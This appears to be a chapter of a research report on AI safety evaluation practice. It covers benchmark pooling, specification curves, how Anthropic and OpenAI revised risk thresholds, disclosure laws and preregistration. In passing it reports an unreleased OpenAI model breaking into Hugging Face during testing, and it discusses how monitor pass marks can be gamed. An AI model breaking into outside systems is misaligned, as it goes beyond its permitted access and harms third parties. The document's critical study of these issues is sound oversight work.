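### What pooling hides

The multi-agent scaffold met Gringras's equivalence margin on pooled safety, but it didn't leave the individual benchmarks unchanged.

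| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The multi-agent scaffold's pooled change is small because gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of a large loss on BBQ. Only 4 of the 12 separate comparisons met the two-point margin. The pooled figure also depends on how many questions each benchmark contains. Without BBQ, the multi-agent scaffold would have raised pooled safety by about 2.3 points.

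Even the drop in BBQ accuracy depends on which questions are scored. In BBQ's ambiguous questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the unbiased response is to say so. The multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy on these questions from 96.8% to 98.6%. Where the passage did contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. An evaluator who scored only the ambiguous questions could report that the scaffold reduced bias.

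Pooling results across models hides large differences between them. Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Gringras estimates the reliability of a composite safety score on these benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, and advises against basing deployment decisions on such a score.

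### Specification curves

When many choices are defensible, an analyst can run all the reasonable combinations and show every result. A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with a panel underneath marking the choices behind each one. Readers can then see whether a finding holds across all the combinations or depends on one choice.

Gringras's main curve has 18 specifications, combining three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two rules for unreadable answers. It compares the odds of a safe answer under each scaffold with the odds under direct prompting, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For map-reduce, the ratio ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, with a median of 0.62, and all 18 results were significant. Fifteen were significant for the multi-agent scaffold and 12 for ReAct.

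All 18 specifications include TruthfulQA, where map-reduce did the most harm. Gringras's per-benchmark results imply that leaving out TruthfulQA would have cut the pooled loss from 7.3 points to less than two. A specification curve tests only the choices its author varies, so agreement across specifications can be less reassuring than it looks.

A broader, exploratory specification curve varies nine choices across 384 specifications, using five models. In the 256 specifications that include map-reduce, the median ratio was 0.76, and the ratio was below 1 in 249 and significantly so in 233. The multi-agent scaffold slightly but significantly reduced safety in the main analysis, yet 74.2% of the exploratory specifications showed a significant improvement. An author could have published either result with a defensible analysis. The 74.2% is not the probability that the scaffold helps, because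 the specifications reuse the same answers and an author can change the percentage by adding more specifications of one type.

Both curves are smaller than planned. The preregistration listed 29 analytic choices and roughly 1,000 to 2,000 specifications. Gringras records the reduction as a deviation. The first version of the main curve also did not account for the same questions recurring across models and scaffolds. Correcting this did not change the estimates, but it made 13 more of the 54 results statistically significant.

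A specification curve also can't reveal a mistake that affects every specification. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, Gringras's scoring program took a single capital letter as the answer, so it read the "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that..." as option I. The error created most of a 48-point gap between two frameworks, which shrank to 15 points after the fix. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw answers alongside their scores.

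## Thresholds in company safety policies and assurance reports

How an evaluator scores an eval matters most when a company has promised to act on the result. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish safety policies in which they promise to take certain actions if a model reaches a capability threshold. Their staff use judgment at every step between the score and the action. Anthropic and OpenAI have also rewritten their thresholds, sometimes while a model was close to one.

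### From an eval result to a duty

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI systems that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Once a model reaches it, Anthropic promises to maintain protections such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. The threshold doesn't specify a test, so staff have to choose a proxy and a pass mark.

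Anthropic's experts draft the assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, learn of the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create. The chief executive therefore helps decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that would make it more expensive to release.

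In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic specified evaluations in advance and aimed for a sixfold scaling buffer between the models it tested and the dangerous level. In October 2024, it replaced the prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

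Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public log of policy changes, where it lists its lapses during the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. Staff swapped the specified autonomy tasks for others they considered better, and the evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

The complaint about fixed tests has merit. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based evals for automated research had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so a pass mark on them could no longer distinguish one model from the next. But an open-ended argument lets analysts pick the evidence after seeing it. Gelman and Loken warned that analysts who do this in good faith will usually feel that the data left only one sensible choice.

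### One threshold, three wordings

Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that could dramatically speed up research, including research on AI itself. It added this threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The table shows how the wording changed in 2026, from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) through *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) to version 3.4.

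| In force from | What meets the threshold | Pace used for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 February (3.0) | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | Progress in 2018–2024 |
| 2 April (3.1) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubled pace, plausibly due in large part to automation, that "could lead to" further acceleration | The pace expected without significant help from AI |
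| 8 July (3.4) | The same, except that further acceleration must seem likely | That pace, and also the fastest sustained pace observed without such help |

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' worth of progress, at the usual rate, in one year. In Anthropic's example, if effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the pace.

Anthropic presented the April change in its public log as a clarification, because people could have read the February text as referring to a doubling of researchers' productivity. In the policy's own changelog, it conceded that the change was partly substantive. The comparison moved from the rate of progress between 2018 and 2024, which outsiders can measure, to the rate at which AI would be advancing now without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

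The July change settled a question raised in discussion, which was whether the threshold should count a case where AI progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. Anthropic decided that it should not, because it wants the threshold to capture the onset of runaway acceleration. Suppose the fastest past pace was 1.0, the pace without AI would now be 0.6, and the actual pace is 1.3. The actual pace is about 2.2 times what Anthropic would expect without AI, which is enough to meet the threshold under the April wording. But it is only 1.3 times the fastest past pace, which is not enough under the July wording.

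The reason is sensible, but the change can only make the threshold harder to meet, because anything that meets the July wording also meets the April wording.

### Just under two in August, met in November

Version 3.4 took effect a week before 15 July, the date of the models that Anthropic assessed in its next report, *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic published the report on 14 August and acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

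The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the true factor would have had almost even odds of being above two. Both "less than two" and "about two" describe 1.97 accurately, but they give readers different impressions.

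In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

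METR also spent 11 weeks making its own estimate, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the evaluators analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. A specification curve for this estimate would therefore have points on both sides of the threshold.

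The choice of baseline matters as well. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1.0 to 2.0 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and

2.0 / 1.2 = 1.67

By these figures, Anthropic had doubled its previous pace but had not reached twice the pace it would have had without AI. The result would then have been the same under the April wording as under the July wording. This is only a rough check, because METR measured well-defined tasks, while Anthropic's threshold refers to AI capabilities in aggregate.

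Anthropic left the wording alone through the autumn, but its verdict changed. On 1 September, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it reported that the new model's effect on its research was in line with existing trends. It then filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and amended it twice. Zinner compared the three versions:

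- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

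On 9 November, the day before that last filing, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) had tested an early version and, in observations recorded on 23 September, found it a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. As Zinner points out, the card and the filing can both be right, because the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's future pace.

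Anthropic did not rewrite the rule to fit the November finding. It had allowed an expected doubling to count since April, and had last changed the wording four months before the finding. Counting expectations is reasonable because benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished.

An expectation has no score that outsiders can check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redactions included Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

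### What the finding obliges Anthropic to do

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research.

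According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now commits to pursue goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap if the automated-research threshold is reached. These goals include ambitious security research and logs of all critical AI development work. Anthropic says the roadmap contains public goals against which it will grade itself, not hard commitments.

Anthropic has stricter duties once it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one it concludes has crossed the threshold. Any heavily redacted risk report covering such a model must go to an outside reviewer. Anthropic must also delay development in some circumstances, for example if it is clearly ahead of every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

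But the November finding concerns future models and the overall pace of progress, and the system card concludes that the newest released model falls short, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable. Anthropic may have met its threshold without triggering the strictest duties attached to it.

### OpenAI's critical cyber threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. On 18 August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also attributes the rewrite to an incident in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI explained the change by saying that most of the framework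 dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building.

The result came before the new rule, so any new definition of "critical" will be post hoc for Astra. Whoever drafts it will know roughly which wordings would put Astra over the threshold. The revision may still be justified, because a framework mostly written in 2023 could easily fit badly by 2026, and a company often discovers this only when a model gets near a threshold.

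OpenAI's actions in the meantime count against the suspicion that it only wanted to avoid the label. It paused training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. From 7 August, eleven days before the announcement, it monitored everything Astra did with tools. The monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. However, the break-in gave OpenAI other reasons to take these steps. The best evidence would be Astra's eval results judged under both the old and new definitions, with an explanation if the conclusions differ.

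### Safeguards before a threshold is shown to be met

OpenAI added its safeguards when Astra might have reached the critical level, without waiting for proof. Anthropic did something similar on 10 February 2026, when it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy at the time required a written case about the risks of misaligned behaviour once a model crossed one of its automated-research thresholds. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like.

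Anthropic had promised on record to do so when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, before anyone could see how Opus 4.6 would turn out. The promise covered every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That condition is much easier to judge than whether a model can do a researcher's job. Anthropic's security research is another early safeguard. The company had launched the projects by April, seven months before it declared the automated-research threshold met.

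Acting early has the same effect as lowering a classifier's threshold. The company will sometimes adopt safeguards it didn't need, but it is less likely to miss a dangerous model, and the exact pass mark matters less. Someone still has to judge when a model is close enough to justify safeguards, and that judgment can be wrong. For example, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

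Crossing a threshold also does not guarantee that the promised safeguards work. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk upward.

### Better proxy or moved bar

A developer may revise a threshold because it learned that the old one was a poor proxy, or because a model was about to reach it.

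There is evidence that some thresholds are poor proxies for risk. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had originally chosen, didn't warrant them, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing. An outside review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), objects that Anthropic's argument for low risk overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

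Critics worry more that developers can revise their own commitments. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act as if a threshold had been crossed when a model is obviously risky but technically below it. He would still like them to honour thresholds that they think shouldn't count, because otherwise the commitment means little. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), written after the Mythos 5.2 card appeared, he accused Anthropic of "gaslighting" its readers about automated research.

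Holden Karnofsky defended the February rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had created that impression by describing the policy in conversation as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

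The February rewrite is the easiest of these changes to classify because Anthropic openly reduced what it was willing to promise on its own. Its main stated reason was that a developer that pauses alone may leave the least careful companies to set the pace. That may be a good reason, but it isn't a discovery about a proxy.

The 26 May revision of the threshold for novel biological weapons raised the bar in one respect and lowered it in another. The old wording covered AI that could significantly help expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new wording, the AI must be able to replace scarce world-class specialists, but damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough. Anthropic used the new wording when it reported on 1 September that Mythos 5.1 fell short of this threshold, and a reader can't tell from the executive summary whether the model would also have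 fallen short under the old wording.

The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic changed its automated-research threshold in July to avoid meeting it. The timing is awkward, because Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet a week before the date of an assessment that put the company just under it. But Anthropic gave a specific reason for the change, and four months later it declared the threshold met under the harder wording, which a company determined to avoid that finding would be unlikely to do.

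The declaration wasn't entirely against Anthropic's interests, though. Meeting the threshold no longer automatically requires the company to stop anything, and a company about to sell shares may benefit from appearing to accelerate. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese trade-press report on the 2 November amendment, observes that such disclosures support Anthropic's claims of technical superiority while warning investors of new safety constraints.

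Several records would help to show whether a company changed a threshold because it had learned something or because it wanted to avoid crossing it. Anthropic already publishes old versions of its policy, the changes between them and brief reasons, and requires the board to approve each change. It would help more to know what estimate of acceleration the drafters had on 8 July. If they had no recent estimate, or one far from two, the timing was probably a coincidence, but an estimate of 1.97 would make the change look worse.

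A developer could also score its latest model under both the old and new wording of a threshold and publish both verdicts. If a threshold depends on expectations, the developer could deposit dated forecasts with an outside reviewer, preferably in a tamper-evident form. Reviewers can also keep records of both versions. When Anthropic planned to revise its February risk report, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the original and the expected revision, with an appendix on the differences between them.

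### What California requires companies to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires some of this disclosure. As *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it, companies choose their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies get powers to verify the companies' claims.

The largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, including the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe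 and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

SB 53's requirement to publish a justification for every material change creates a useful record, but the law lets the company choose the threshold and doesn't oblige it to publish a pass mark before running a test. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. If it changes only its Responsible Scaling Policy, it may therefore not have to publish a justification.

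### Pass marks in Singapore's assurance reports

Companies may not publish their pass marks even when asked to. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme for testing AI applications, asks participants in writing to publish the thresholds they used. The developer of a tool called PRML read all 29 case studies published in 2025 and 2026 and summarised the results in a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations. According to the proposal, a reader could work out the rule for passing or failing in 3 of the 29. Only one gave an explicit numerical threshold, the 80% benchmark that auditors commonly use to check hiring tools for bias.

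The developer has an interest in this result, because PRML exists to prove that someone set a threshold before a test, and the proposal asks for up to $25,000 to continue the work. Judging whether a reader can "recover" a decision rule is also partly subjective, and one person did all the counts. Others can recheck the coding, because the developer has published a ledger with an entry for each document. A few errors wouldn't change the result much. If the developer had overlooked a usable rule in five more case studies, 21 of the 29 would still lack one.

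The audit shows what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. One assurance firm told the developer that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing starts. A firm like that may have followed good practice in every case but left the pass mark out of the published case study. Readers couldn't tell it apart from a firm that chose the pass mark after seeing the score.

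The proposal also contains a small example of a revised threshold. The developer had promised to stop seeking money for the project unless it met an adoption target by 1 December 2026, then moved the deadline to 1 February 2027 and widened the target to include a paid contract. The developer attributed the new date to the timing of pending funding decisions. Both changes make the target easier to reach, but the developer announced them in a dated correction before either deadline, so readers can judge the reason.

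## What preregistration has changed in medicine, psychology and AI

Preregistration is an attempt by medical researchers and psychologists to make a routine of keeping dated records like the PRML developer's. In principle this removes optimistic bias, as fixing the cutoff beforehand did in Levis and colleagues' resampled studies. But it works only if researchers write a specific plan, follow it and disclose any changes. Large heart trials reported benefits far less often once registration became standard, and psychologists confirm fewer hypotheses when a journal accepts their plan in advance. Ordinary preregistration in psychology, without that advance acceptance, shows no such difference, and auditors in both fields keep finding undisclosed changes to plans.

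### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. The treatment significantly improved the primary outcome, the trial's main measure of success, in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and in 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on (8%). None of the earlier research teams had registered their trial before publishing, but all the later ones had done so on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers must name their primary and secondary outcomes.

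Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to present such a measure as their main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a benefit, close to the 57% among the earlier trials. Outcome switching could therefore explain nearly all of the decline, but this doesn't show that the earlier teams switched outcomes. They named a primary outcome in 23 of their 30 papers, though readers can't tell when they chose it.

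Registration began for all trials in the sample at the same time, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin tested some of the alternatives. Later trials didn't use tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of earlier trials. Nearly all the later trials had some industry support, which should have made positive results more likely. Better routine care is harder to rule out, because a new drug adds less when patients already get good treatment. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

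The type of outcome also changed, but this explains little of the fall in the share of trials finding a benefit. By a rough count from the published list of trials, 16 of the 30 earlier ones measured something indirect, such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Drugs often improve such measures without preventing deaths. Among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the share finding a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

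Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its registry entry came before publication, even if the trial had already started. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, so many teams probably registered their outcomes partway through the trial. Registering that late can still stop a team from switching outcomes at the end.

### Registered reports and ordinary preregistration

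Psychologists preregister in two ways. Usually they post a dated plan on a public site, run the study and submit the finished paper like any other. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and, before the results exist, agrees to publish the study. The journal then can't reject the paper for lacking a significant result, so the researchers gain nothing by hunting for one.

Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers, which they found by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis". The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers, according to van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) in *Preregistration in practice*.

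Bias in the ordinary papers could produce a gap that wide, but so could other things. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, points out that only three journals in that sample published both kinds of paper, so the registered reports may have come from journals with stricter editors. Ordinary papers may also put a confirmed hypothesis first, while registered reports keep to the order of the plan. And researchers may reserve registered reports for ideas they doubt, because the journal has promised to publish even if the idea fails.

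O'Mahony addressed some of this by matching each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, and by counting every hypothesis. On average, 46% of hypotheses in the registered reports had full or partial support, compared with 78% in the ordinary papers. The gap is smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found but still large, and the two studies counted hypotheses differently. O'Mahony's coders knew which papers were registered reports, and matching by journal can't correct for differences in what researchers choose to test.

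Low quality seems unlikely to explain why registered reports find fewer positive results, although poor studies also tend to find nothing. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports alongside 57 ordinary papers. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty.

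For ordinary preregistration, by contrast, van den Akker and colleagues found practically the same share of positive results in 193 preregistered studies as in 193 matched studies without preregistration. They excluded registered reports. Schäfer and Schwarz, and Toth and colleagues, combined the two kinds of preregistration and found gaps smaller than those for registered reports alone but larger than van den Akker and colleagues found.

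| Comparison | Type of preregistration | Results counted | Positive, preregistered | Positive, other papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | First hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| O'Mahony | Registered reports | All hypotheses | 46% | 78% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both | Formally stated hypotheses | 48% | Over 60% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both | First result on the main question | 64% | 79% |
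| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary only | All hypotheses | 69% | 68% |

The journal's promise to publish may matter more than the dated plan, because a plan doesn't oblige anybody to publish a disappointing result. A developer could likewise preregister a pass mark and then not report that the model missed it.

But the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. In the preregistered studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis. In the others, they counted nearly every test in the results section, including minor ones, which probably lowered the share of positive results. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 99% confidence interval compatible with a true share of positive results in preregistered studies from about 55% to 79%. Preregistration was associated with better planning. The preregistered studies had a median of 216 participants,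 compared with 116 in the others, and 55% justified their sample size with a power analysis, compared with 23%.

The plan's level of detail may also matter. Hilda Bastian, in PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, describes a study by Abel Brodeur and colleagues of randomised trials in economics. Preregistered trials showed as many signs of p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant) as the others, but trials with a full analysis plan seemed to show fewer.

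### Vague plans and undisclosed changes

Medical researchers have been checking papers against plans the longest. Outcome switching means dropping a registered outcome, adding a new one, or swapping a primary outcome with a secondary one. According to *Discrepancy review*, meta-analyses covering more than 6,000 publications, mostly in clinical medicine, estimate that 29–37% of registered studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50–75% in a secondary one.

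Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each trial's reported outcomes with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began, and did not count changes that the paper disclosed. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. The trial teams correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without disclosing them, an average of more than five per trial.

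Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although all five journals endorse the reporting standard that the letters cited. The *New England Journal* replied that it uses its own judgment about which outcomes to report.

A trial's published outcomes can differ from its registered ones for reasons other than bias, for example when a team drops an outcome because the equipment broke. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review of 27 audits, found that a median of 31% of trials had changed their primary outcome. Eight of those audits checked the direction of the changes, which favoured significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought the real figure was higher,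 since auditors rarely see everything a team measured. A study of stroke trials, cited in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, found that papers with negative findings tended to omit outcomes, while those with positive findings tended to add them.

Psychologists' plans have often been too vague to check. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) collected the first 38 plans behind papers that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They set aside four because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan, and seven because the plans lacked basic details, most often the statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed the plan throughout and one disclosed every change. The other 24 made at least one change without fully disclosing it. These changes concerned the analysis in 13 studies,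 the rules for excluding data in 12 and the sample size in 5.

Some changes were trivial, such as when one team planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and reported it. But Claesen and colleagues treated a vague plan as followed whenever it was compatible with what the researchers had done. A researcher who registers "we will exclude outliers" can hardly break that plan, whichever cutoff they use. The count of changes therefore understates how much freedom the researchers kept.

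Later papers have the same problems. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a study of 459 preregistered psychology studies in which 52% left out a registered hypothesis and 57% added an unregistered one. Peer reviewers could catch these discrepancies, but in a sample of 201 preregistered articles with public reviews, only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration, and 10% discussed how it related to the paper.

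### Weak theories and severe tests

Some psychologists think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that it is redundant at best. If a theory determines what to predict and how to test it, readers can check the reasoning without knowing when it was written down. A successful prediction reveals little about a theory too weak to do this, even if the prediction was preregistered. Chris Donkin, a co-author, argued at a Royal Society workshop in 2024 that "I said it beforehand" is as arbitrary a reason for an analysis as the size of its p-value.

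Preregistering a threshold, such as a judge cutoff of 0.25 or a pass mark of 80%, doesn't make it correct. This objection matters in AI safety because hardly any threshold there is based on theory.

Bastian answers in PLOS Blogs that picking a result by its p-value is the opposite of arbitrary, because it distorts the literature in one direction. Defenders of preregistration also argue that a dated plan lets readers judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely a false claim was to fail it. Suppose a monitor catches 75% of attacks and its developer wants to claim that it catches at least 80%. On 100 new attacks, it has about a 15% chance of catching 80 or more by luck, so a pass mark of 80 fixed in advance would expose the false claim about 85% of the time. If the developer picks the pass mark after seeing the score, they can always choose one that the monitor meets. The developer could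 report that "the monitor met its pass mark" in either case, and without a dated record readers can't tell whether the mark was fixed in advance.

That seems a sufficient reason to keep the record, even when the number in it is arbitrary, but it answers only part of the objection. A monitor that passes a severe test on 100 attacks probably catches most attacks of that kind, but a date stamp doesn't show whether those were the right attacks to test.

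Preregistration may also narrow what researchers report. At the same workshop, the psychologist E.J. Wagenmakers warned of "model myopia", the habit of running and reporting a single statistical model. An evaluator who registered one threshold for MTK and published only that result would hide the jump in MTK's detection rate just beyond that threshold. Evaluators can prevent this by committing in the plan to report the whole curve as well as the headline figure.

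### Running the test before registering it

Clinical trials take years and leave dated records, so outsiders can often tell when a team registered late. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* examined five psychiatry journals that require registration before the first patient enrols. Of 181 trials covered by the rule, 21 had no registration. Dates in the papers and the register showed that researchers had registered 61 of the other 160 after the trial began, about half of them a year or more late.

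It is hard to verify that a computer experiment was registered before it was run. *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for simulation studies, in which statisticians test their methods on artificial data. A statistician can run the simulation in an afternoon, look at the results, and register the plan the next morning. Banning preliminary runs would be impractical because researchers need them to find bugs and decide how large the simulation should be.

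Most AI evals have the same weakness. A developer can run the classifier on the test prompts in private, find the threshold that gives the best result, register that threshold and then run the "official" test on the same prompts. The official result will be almost identical to the private one, and just as inflated as if the threshold had never been registered. Using new prompts for every run doesn't solve the problem if the developer can choose which run to call official. With five private runs on separate sets of 100 attacks, a monitor with a true catch rate of 75% has about a 55% chance of reaching 80% at least once.

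Preregistration is more convincing when nobody could have run the test beforehand. For instance, Anthropic made its promise about sabotage reports before Opus 4.6, so it couldn't have fitted the promise to that model's results.

Siepe and colleagues think the main benefit of preregistering a simulation is that readers learn which conditions the researchers considered and why, and can then judge whether the results support the conclusions. They consider registered reports especially promising for simulations. They don't recommend preregistering every simulation, though, because they think it helps most with mature methods and least with newly proposed ones. By the same reasoning, a fixed plan would help a good deal when a company is about to release a model because it met a pass mark, and only a little when a team is exploring a new kind of deception probe.

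### Preregistration in machine learning

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. According to Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, these workshops used the word for what psychologists call registered reports, with reviewers accepting a paper before its authors ran the experiments. That takes a pool of qualified reviewers. Hofman and colleagues propose something lighter, which needs only a third party to date the forms:

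1. Before training a model, the researcher records the question, the outcome to predict, how they will split and filter the data, the metric and the baselines. If the metric needs a threshold, they state it.
2. They train and validate models as freely as they like.
3. Before opening the test set, they record the final model and its settings, any change to the earlier answers, and whether they have already had access to the test data.
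4. They run the test and report the planned results, along with any departures.

The early record matters because researchers can make a problem look easy by redefining it. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts how far a social media post will spread. It can be nearly 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, yet explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts. Few posts reach ten, so a model that always predicted "no" would also do well on the yes-or-no version. A researcher who tried both versions during training might publish the yes-or-no result and forget the other, without misusing the test set.

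Hofman and colleagues tried the forms on six PhD students, who each built a model that predicts depression in teenagers from survey answers. Each student had one 90-minute session, including an introduction to the forms and a closing interview. One student decided to turn a graded answer into a yes or no and had to be reminded to specify the cutoff. Another registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the average and stuck to it even after coming to think that the most common answer would work better.

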